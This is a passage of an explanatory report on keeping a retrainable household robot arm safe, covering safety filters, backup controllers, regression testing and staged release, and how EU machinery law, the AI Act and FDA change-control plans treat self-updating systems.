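Even a correctly written filter depends on accurate sensor data. If the person is 0.5 metres away but the camera estimates 0.7, the filter allows 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.2. If the camera misses the person, the filter applies no limit. Lindemann and colleagues' error limits help with wrong distance estimates, but only if the maker has measured how large the camera's errors can be in that kitchen.

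The simple distance rule also assumes that the arm can change speed immediately. Suppose someone leans into view half a metre away while the arm is carrying tea towards them at 0.4 metres per second. The filter commands a lower speed, but the arm can slow by only 0.2 metres per second each second without spilling. It needs 0.4 metres to stop, so it ends up 10 centimetres from the person. A better *h* would also subtract this braking distance, requiring a gap of at least 0.7 metres at that speed.

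A person's movement can make the rule impossible to satisfy. If someone half a metre away walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the rule holds only if the arm retreats at 1.4 metres per second. The kitchen robot is limited to 0.25 metres per second, so no permitted command is enough. The distance formula isn't a valid barrier function here, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The maker can start slowing the robot earlier, but it can't promise that a person will never walk into a stationary arm.

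The formula also gives the same answer for an empty cup and a mug of hot tea. The maker could add a second function for tilt, such as 10 degrees minus the mug's current angle, and a third for acceleration. The right limits would depend on how full the mug is, and the robot would need a temperature sensor to detect whether the liquid could scald someone.

Adding rules can also create conflicts between them. A robot moving at 0.25 metres per second must decelerate at 1.25 metres per second squared to stop within 0.2 seconds. If the tea it carries spills at decelerations above 0.25 metres per second squared, the robot can't both stop in time and avoid a spill when someone suddenly steps in front of it. The maker has to decide beforehand whether to risk a spill or a collision, or keep the robot far enough from people to avoid the choice. A strict rule to stay 0.3 metres from every part of a person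 would also prevent the robot from handing over the mug. The maker would need a different rule for the receiving hand than for the face, and would have to justify the difference in a new hazard analysis.

### Handing control to something simpler

When the filter can't find a safe command, a backup controller can take over. It might only slow the arm evenly and keep the gripper closed, and it doesn't learn from the owner's demonstrations or corrections. The policy may contain billions of weights, but the backup is simple enough for the maker to check at every approved speed and load.

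The backup has to start while it can still succeed. At each step, a switching program can predict where the arm would stop if it carried out the policy's next command and the backup then took over. If that point is too close to a person, the backup takes over immediately. At 0.25 metres per second, one more command lasting a tenth of a second moves the arm 2.5 centimetres, and braking over 0.2 seconds moves it another 2.5 centimetres. To keep the arm 0.3 metres from a stationary person, the backup must take over when the arm is 0.35 metres away. If the arm is carrying tea and has to brake over a full second, the backup must take over at 0.45 metres.

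A monitor could trigger the backup instead, but if it detected only 76% of failures, the policy would stay in control during the other 24%. A switching rule based on distance avoids this, although it covers only hazards that can be described by distance.

Stopping the robot isn't enough if it has already tilted a mug of tea over someone's lap. A backup controller would have to level the mug, move it away and perhaps put it down, which would require knowing where the table is. Each addition makes the controller harder to verify, so the maker may do better to forbid positions in which simply stopping would be dangerous.

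Safety also depends on the parts being independent. If the policy, filter and backup all use one camera, a smear on its lens can disable all three. The kitchen robot's range sensor is valuable partly because it doesn't rely on the cameras. Nvidia plans similar redundancy for humanoids, according to a Business Report summary of a Bloomberg story. Its safety system would combine the robot's own computers with external sensors, so that one system can override another that has misread a situation. One component, a framework called Halos, is meant to standardise how robots are tested and monitored. The article gives no test results.

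### When the filter learns too

If the maker has shown that a fixed filter stops the arm from approaching a stationary person too fast, the maker can retrain the policy without showing this again, because the evidence doesn't depend on how π₁ or π₂ generates commands. The evidence does depend on the arm, the load and the sensors, so a worn brake or a heavy mug can invalidate it.

The evidence no longer applies if the maker also retrains the filter. Suppose the maker updates a learned barrier function with the owner's tea lessons, in which she safely brings the mug within 10 centimetres of the recipient. Retraining may reduce the function's safety margin to that distance, changing *h* from distance minus 0.3 metres to distance minus 0.1 metres. At half a metre, *h* is then 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the filter allows a command of 0.4 metres per second that it used to cut to 0.2.

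The lessons that introduced the new hazard have therefore weakened the limit that should have contained it. A careless operator or an attacker could shift that limit in the same way. If the filter and policy learn from the same recordings, they may share mistakes, so their agreement is poor evidence that a command is safe.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, describe a method that learns the barrier function and policy together, treating the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. The boundary between them moves throughout training because the learner's states change with its policy. They report fewer collisions in simulated navigation and tested the method on a real robot avoiding obstacles. This may be a good way to learn safer behaviour, but an assessor who tests the boundary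 during training can't assume that it will stay the same as training continues.

Vishwakarma and colleagues also suggest a way to combine known limits with learned ones, though they didn't test it:

*h* = the smaller of *h*_fixed and *h*_learned

A state then counts as safe only if both functions are at least zero. If the learned function moves its boundary to 10 centimetres, the fixed function still keeps the arm 30 centimetres away. Learning can add forbidden places, such as the space above a laptop, but it can't remove the original limit.

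The maker would still have to test each new version of the combined filter, because two rules that work separately may together leave no permitted command. For example, the learned part might forbid the arm's only route away from a person, leaving the robot stuck beside them with a full mug.

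## Approving a retrained policy

A fixed distance limit still works after retraining, but most of the evidence about the kitchen robot comes from tests of π₁. Before the maker sends π₂ to customers' homes, it has to decide which of that evidence it can reuse and which tests it must repeat.

### Why a small change in the data matters

Safety engineers present their evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One step in the kitchen robot's case might be that π₁ broke no limit in 300 runs with cups. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, warn that developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the data will affect a model. The old safety case may therefore not hold for a model retrained with twenty tea lessons added to thousands of older recordings. Under current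 practice, developers would repeat the whole assessment.

The maker can reuse the old results if it can show how often the two versions act differently:

failure rate of π₂ ≤ failure rate of π₁ + share of runs in which they differ

π₂ can add failures only in runs where it acts differently from π₁, because both versions succeed or fail together when they act identically throughout a run. Suppose tests bound π₁'s failure rate at 1%, and the maker adds the gated tea module described earlier, whose gate should open in at most about 1% of cup runs. Then π₂ fails in at most about 2% of cup runs. Each of the two 1% bounds holds with 95% confidence, so the 2% bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

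If the maker retrains the whole network instead, nearly every run will differ at least slightly. The share of differing runs is then close to 100%, so the formula gives no useful bound.

### Matching the effort to the change

Picardi and colleagues, who work at the University of York, want the work of reassessing a model to be proportionate to the change. They call their proposal transfer assurance, and it has three stages:

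1. **Initial development.** The developers build the first safety case with AMLAS, the York group's method for assessing machine-learning components. They then set up monitors for assumptions that could become false. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices needs a monitor that detects other voices.
2. **Change analysis.** A monitor raises a flag, or a developer wants to improve the model. People then work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may restrict how the system is used instead of retraining it.
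3. **Redevelopment.** The developers retrain the model, repeat the affected parts of the assessment and update the monitors.

The developers choose the retraining method partly to reduce reassessment. If the kitchen robot's maker adds 50 recordings of cups lying on their sides and freezes most of the network, the maker still has to check the new recordings and test the new policy, but might not have to re-examine the older data or the frozen layers.

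This is a sensible aim, but the paper describes a process without testing it. Picardi and colleagues state that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a model that learns incrementally. They also have no guidance on when to collect more data, relabel existing data or restrict the system's use.

John Rushby's "just-in-time certification" could also reduce the work, because a monitor that enforces a written requirement doesn't depend on which policy is installed. The maker would still have to test π₂ for anything the requirements don't cover, such as how gently it puts down a cup.

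A conventional self-adapting system monitors a robot, analyses any problem, plans a change and carries it out. RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, adds a step before the change takes effect. Simulations, and if necessary experiments on the robot, must show that the robot can still work safely. A separate checker supervises this process in case its assumptions are wrong.

In one planned demonstration, a robot that dismantles laptops encounters a screw it can't remove. It proposes another tool or a different force, and the system simulates the new plan before the robot tries it. A similar check could show whether the kitchen robot would stop in time while carrying a heavy mug, but it would reveal the scalding hazard only if the safety requirements covered hot liquid.

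### From candidate to release

A cautious maker could take each retrained policy through five steps:

1. **Freeze the candidate.** The maker fixes the weights, stored memories, rules, filters and alarm thresholds.
2. **Repeat the safety tests.** These regression tests show whether any protected behaviour has become worse.
3. **Search for new failures in simulation.** The maker can do this first, to reject bad candidates before they control a real arm.
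4. **Release it to a few homes.** The others keep the approved version.
5. **Release it to everyone, with the old version ready.** The maker can then switch back quickly.

Freezing the policy prevents the maker from testing one version and installing another. The maker can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any file changes, and each robot can check it before installation. The maker should also write down the pass marks before testing and record every candidate that fails, because repeated attempts make passing by chance more likely.

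The protected tests for the kitchen robot might look like this (all values are invented):

| Protected behaviour | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when someone comes within 1 m | Roll a dummy towards the arm from different sides | No failures in 300 runs |
| Yields to a hand in its path | Put a soft dummy hand between the cup and the shelf | No failures in 300 runs |
| Refuses heavy objects | Offer full cups and mugs of cold water | No failures in 300 runs |
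| Brakes gently | Measure the peak deceleration in every run | At most 10% above π₁ |
| Keeps hold of the cup during a takeover | Have an operator take control at random moments | No clear fall from a 99% success rate |

The maker can add tests after a near miss, but it shouldn't remove a test because a candidate fails it. The braking test should always use π₁ as its reference rather than the previous policy, because ten successive increases of 10% would make the robot brake 2.6 times as sharply.

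### What a regression test costs

Suppose π₁ keeps hold of the cup in 99% of takeovers and the maker wants to detect a fall to 97%. That is only two percentage points, but it triples the failure rate. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.99 and *p*₂ is 0.97. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, *z*₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall, *z*₂ is 0.842. This gives

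*n* = 6.18 × 0.039 / 0.0004 ≈ 600

At one minute per trial, testing each version takes ten hours per task or protected behaviour, or 100 hours for ten of them. If the maker also retests the old version under the same conditions, the total is 200 hours. A week has only 168, so a maker with one test robot can't keep up with weekly retraining.

Smaller falls in more reliable behaviours take many more trials to detect. Detecting a fall from 99.9% to 99.7% takes about 6,200 trials per version. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. With ten independent tests, a policy that is no worse than before has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Reducing the false-alarm risk in each test to 0.5% keeps the overall risk near 5%, but raises the number of trials to about 1,140 per version for each test.

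Even with 600 trials, a policy whose success rate has fallen to 97% has a 20% chance of passing. For a safety test, the maker may prefer to risk rejecting more good policies to catch more bad ones. For example, it could reject any candidate that fails at least four more times than the old version in 600 trials each. This rule would pass only about 4% of policies that had fallen to 97%, but would reject about 16% of those still at 99%.

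### Simulation and a small release

Simulation makes it easy to run both versions from the same starting positions. If 100,000 simulated runs include 40 in which π₂ fails and π₁ did not, engineers can look for a pattern and repeat those situations with a real arm. The maker should first check that the simulator reproduces π₁'s known results, including its stopping distance. Simulation is better for rejecting a policy than for approving one, because a result with no failures may only mean that the simulator leaves out the hazard.

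Suppose the maker then installs the candidate in ten of its thousand homes, and each home does 20 runs a day, for a total of 200. If the candidate causes a hazardous event once in 1,000 runs, the maker needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. That would take 15 days, and the next weekly update would be ready before then. With 100 homes, it would take a day and a half.

A small release limits the harm from a fault that the tests missed. At the same rate, a week in all thousand homes would cause 140 hazardous events, while 15 days in ten homes would cause about three. Those three events could still injure customers, so the maker shouldn't use a small release to find out whether the robot scalds people. A small release also can't show how the robot behaves around a toddler if none of the homes have children.

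Picardi and colleagues suggest monitoring events that tend to come before accidents, such as emergency stops. If the kitchen robot normally makes an emergency stop in 1% of runs, ten homes should have about 14 stops a week between them. The maker could withdraw the candidate if there were 24 or more in a week. If the stops are independent, a candidate with the normal rate would reach 24 in about 1% of weeks, and one with double the rate would do so in about 80%. But a candidate that makes fewer emergency stops may also be worse, because it may no longer detect people.

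### Going back to the old version

Rollback means restoring an earlier approved version. The robot has to restore that version's memory, rules, filter and alarm thresholds along with its weights, because an old policy with new thresholds is an untested combination. The robot should finish or safely stop the current run before it switches.

The evidence for the old version may no longer hold. If the arm's brake has worn, going back to π₁ won't restore the arm's original stopping distance. The maker should also label the recordings made by the withdrawn policy. Otherwise, the next retraining may use that policy's uncorrected faults as examples of good behaviour and reproduce them.

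Rollback helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. It suits a policy that drops more plastic cups, but it can't undo a scald.

### Proposed limits on each update

Nguyen and colleagues combine several of these ideas in their September 2026 survey of self-evolving humanoids. They propose that every update should pass four checks:

1. **Trust region.** The update may change the robot only by a limited amount, so that people can detect and reverse any harm.
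2. **Verification gate.** The updated robot must pass tests in a physics simulator or a learned model of the world.
3. **Monotonicity.** No measure in a protected set of safety measures may get worse.
4. **Alignment check.** The robot's goals must still match what its operators and users want.

People could also pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical components against change. The checks run roughly from least to most resource-intensive, so the trust region can reject an excessive change before anyone runs a simulation.

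These are proposals, and the survey doesn't test them together on a robot. Nguyen and colleagues introduce the monotonicity rule themselves and know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces it.

A rule that a retrained policy may not score lower on any protected measure would be hard to enforce literally. If two policies both succeed 99% of the time and the maker tests each in 600 trials, the new one will score lower about 44% of the time by chance. With ten protected measures, almost every harmless update would break the rule. The maker therefore has to allow a margin, but it should measure that margin from the originally approved version or the best one since. If it compared each update only with the previous version, ten successive losses of two percentage points could take a 99% success rate down to 79%.

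Protected measures can also conflict. An update that makes the arm stop farther from people may make it brake harder, and a strict rule would block the update even if it made the robot safer overall.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a safety-regression rate, the share of evolution steps at which the robot is outside its permitted region. If two of 52 weekly versions broke a protected limit, the rate would be 3.8%. The rate counts versions rather than injuries, so a bad version in one home counts as much as a bad version in a thousand homes. If the maker calculates the rate from the same tests used to approve updates, it will be zero for released versions even when the tests miss a danger. The maker should use incidents and separate tests instead.

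They add that robot-safety standards are written for robots whose behaviour stays fixed after certification and offer no clear way to recertify one that changes.

### What EU machinery law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has rules on machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules cover, so some home robots may fall outside it. The text doesn't specify whether a kitchen robot is such an appliance.

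If the Regulation does apply, several of its requirements bear on retraining:

| Subject | Requirement | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable learning | The risk assessment must include hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, from the machine's intended evolution | A maker that invites owners to teach the robot should consider hot drinks |
| Task and movement space | The control system must not make a self-evolving machine act beyond its defined task and movement space | A robot approved to put cups on a shelf must not take tea to an armchair |
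| Safety settings | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, if this could create a hazard | Tea lessons must not reduce the safe distance |
| Held objects | Makers must pay particular attention to preventing held objects from falling | This covers the mug as well as the arm |
| Records | The machine must keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload, and data on safety decisions for one year | Investigators can find out which safety software was installed |

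The rule on task and movement space is similar to a validated subset. It limits what the robot may do, no matter how its policy has changed. But a new policy could still be unsafe within those limits, so the maker has to retest the cup task.

The Regulation also requires third-party assessment of some learning systems. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists six categories that need this assessment, including self-evolving safety components that use machine learning. The requirement also covers such systems when they are built into a machine, but not the rest of the machine.

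This distinction gives makers a reason to keep safety functions fixed. If the kitchen robot relies on a fixed range sensor and motor controller for safety, its maker can generally assess the robot without outside help. A learned safety filter would need an outside assessor. The ordinary policy might need one too, if the maker relied on its learned behavior of yielding to hands to keep people safe.

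The meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" is also unclear. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of it. The kitchen robot's policy doesn't change between updates, which suggests that it isn't self-evolving. But the robot's behaviour does change after sale because of its experience. Whether an outside body must assess a learned filter retrained in this way may depend on which reading prevails.

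### When a change counts as substantial

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a machine has gone on sale or into use that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

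If the maker never planned for tea and the robot now needs a temperature sensor connected to its safety controls, that change would probably meet the definition. If the maker had planned for tea, the change wouldn't meet it, but the hazard should have been in the original risk assessment. A retrained policy that brakes twice as sharply might not meet the definition either, if it needs no new protective device. A maker therefore shouldn't use this definition to decide when to retest.

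Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, except a non-professional user who modifies their own machine for their own use. The owner who teaches her robot to carry tea is therefore not treated as its manufacturer. The exemption doesn't cover the maker if it trains a shared policy on her lessons and sends it to a thousand homes. If the maker has reason to believe its robots no longer meet the requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall them.

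### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider had determined them by the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires developers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs.

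The European Union adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 8 July 2026, changing how the AI Act applies to machinery. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the Act.

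The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide to the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which these requirements should apply. The machinery rules will have applied for about a year and a half by then. For high-risk systems that remain directly under the AI Act, the Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

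The guide lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over. They include Article 15, on feedback loops, but not Article 43, on changes determined in advance. Unless the Commission goes further, a robot maker that wants to plan its updates will have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation's definition.

### A model from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already authorises some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI software divides a plan into three parts, which a robot maker could adapt:

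| Part of the plan | What it contains | For the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends | Better grasping of cups that lie on their sides |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release | The recordings allowed, the protected tests and the ten-home trial |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks | Fewer crushed cups, but a possible increase in grip force |

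A retrained robot policy is harder to test than an update to medical image-reading software. A developer can test the new software on thousands of stored scans, because its answer doesn't change the scan. A robot's movement changes what its camera sees next, so a developer can't fully test π₂ on recordings of π₁. Robot makers would need more new trials for each update, even with an approved plan.

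### Every version, or a range of changes

Regulators could require a new approval for every version, or approve a range of changes in advance.

The best argument for requiring approval for every version is that nobody can reliably predict what retraining will do. An update planned to improve grasping can also weaken the robot's response to hands. An outside assessor who sees test results for the actual version might notice this, and has less reason than the maker to release the update on schedule. Requiring approval also discourages needless updates, since each one takes time and money.

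Supporters of advance approval can reply that delay leaves robots with known faults in people's homes. Suppose the current policy pinches someone's fingers once in 100,000 runs, robots in a thousand homes make 20,000 runs a day in total, and the maker has a tested fix. A six-week review would allow about eight more injuries. An advance plan could let the maker release the fix as soon as it passed the agreed tests. The regulator would have examined those tests beforehand and could audit the results.

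Both approaches can require the maker to test every version. They differ mainly in who decides whether the results are good enough, which matters most when the tests may miss something. For small changes to the cup task, advance approval seems reasonable if fixed safeguards limit the harm from a missed fault. The plan should limit behaviour such as speed, force and distance, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in movement. The case for outside approval of every version is stronger for a learned safety filter, because an error in the filter could remove the protection the plan depends on.

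Hot tea needs a new approval either way. If a regulator approves every version, the maker has to submit a new hazard analysis covering scalds, spills and the handover, along with tests using cold water and a dummy. If the regulator wants evidence that the robot spills on someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the maker needs the 500 hours of failure-free runs calculated earlier, and another 500 hours for the next retrained version. The maker would have to retrain much less often, use many test robots or freeze the tea policy.

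The tea task is outside the limits on weight, distance and destination in an advance plan for empty cups. The plan should also keep the tea lessons out of the training data for cup updates. Otherwise, an update that the maker describes as better cup handling might also teach the robot to carry mugs.

The maker could first seek approval for a safer version of the new task. The robot would put a lidded mug of lukewarm tea on a side table while nobody was within 2.3 metres, the distance calculated earlier for gentle braking. The owner would collect the mug after the arm had withdrawn. An advance plan could then allow small improvements in how the robot grips and places the mug. Hotter tea or a direct handover would need separate approval, because either could turn a failure classed as minor in the plan into a serious burn.
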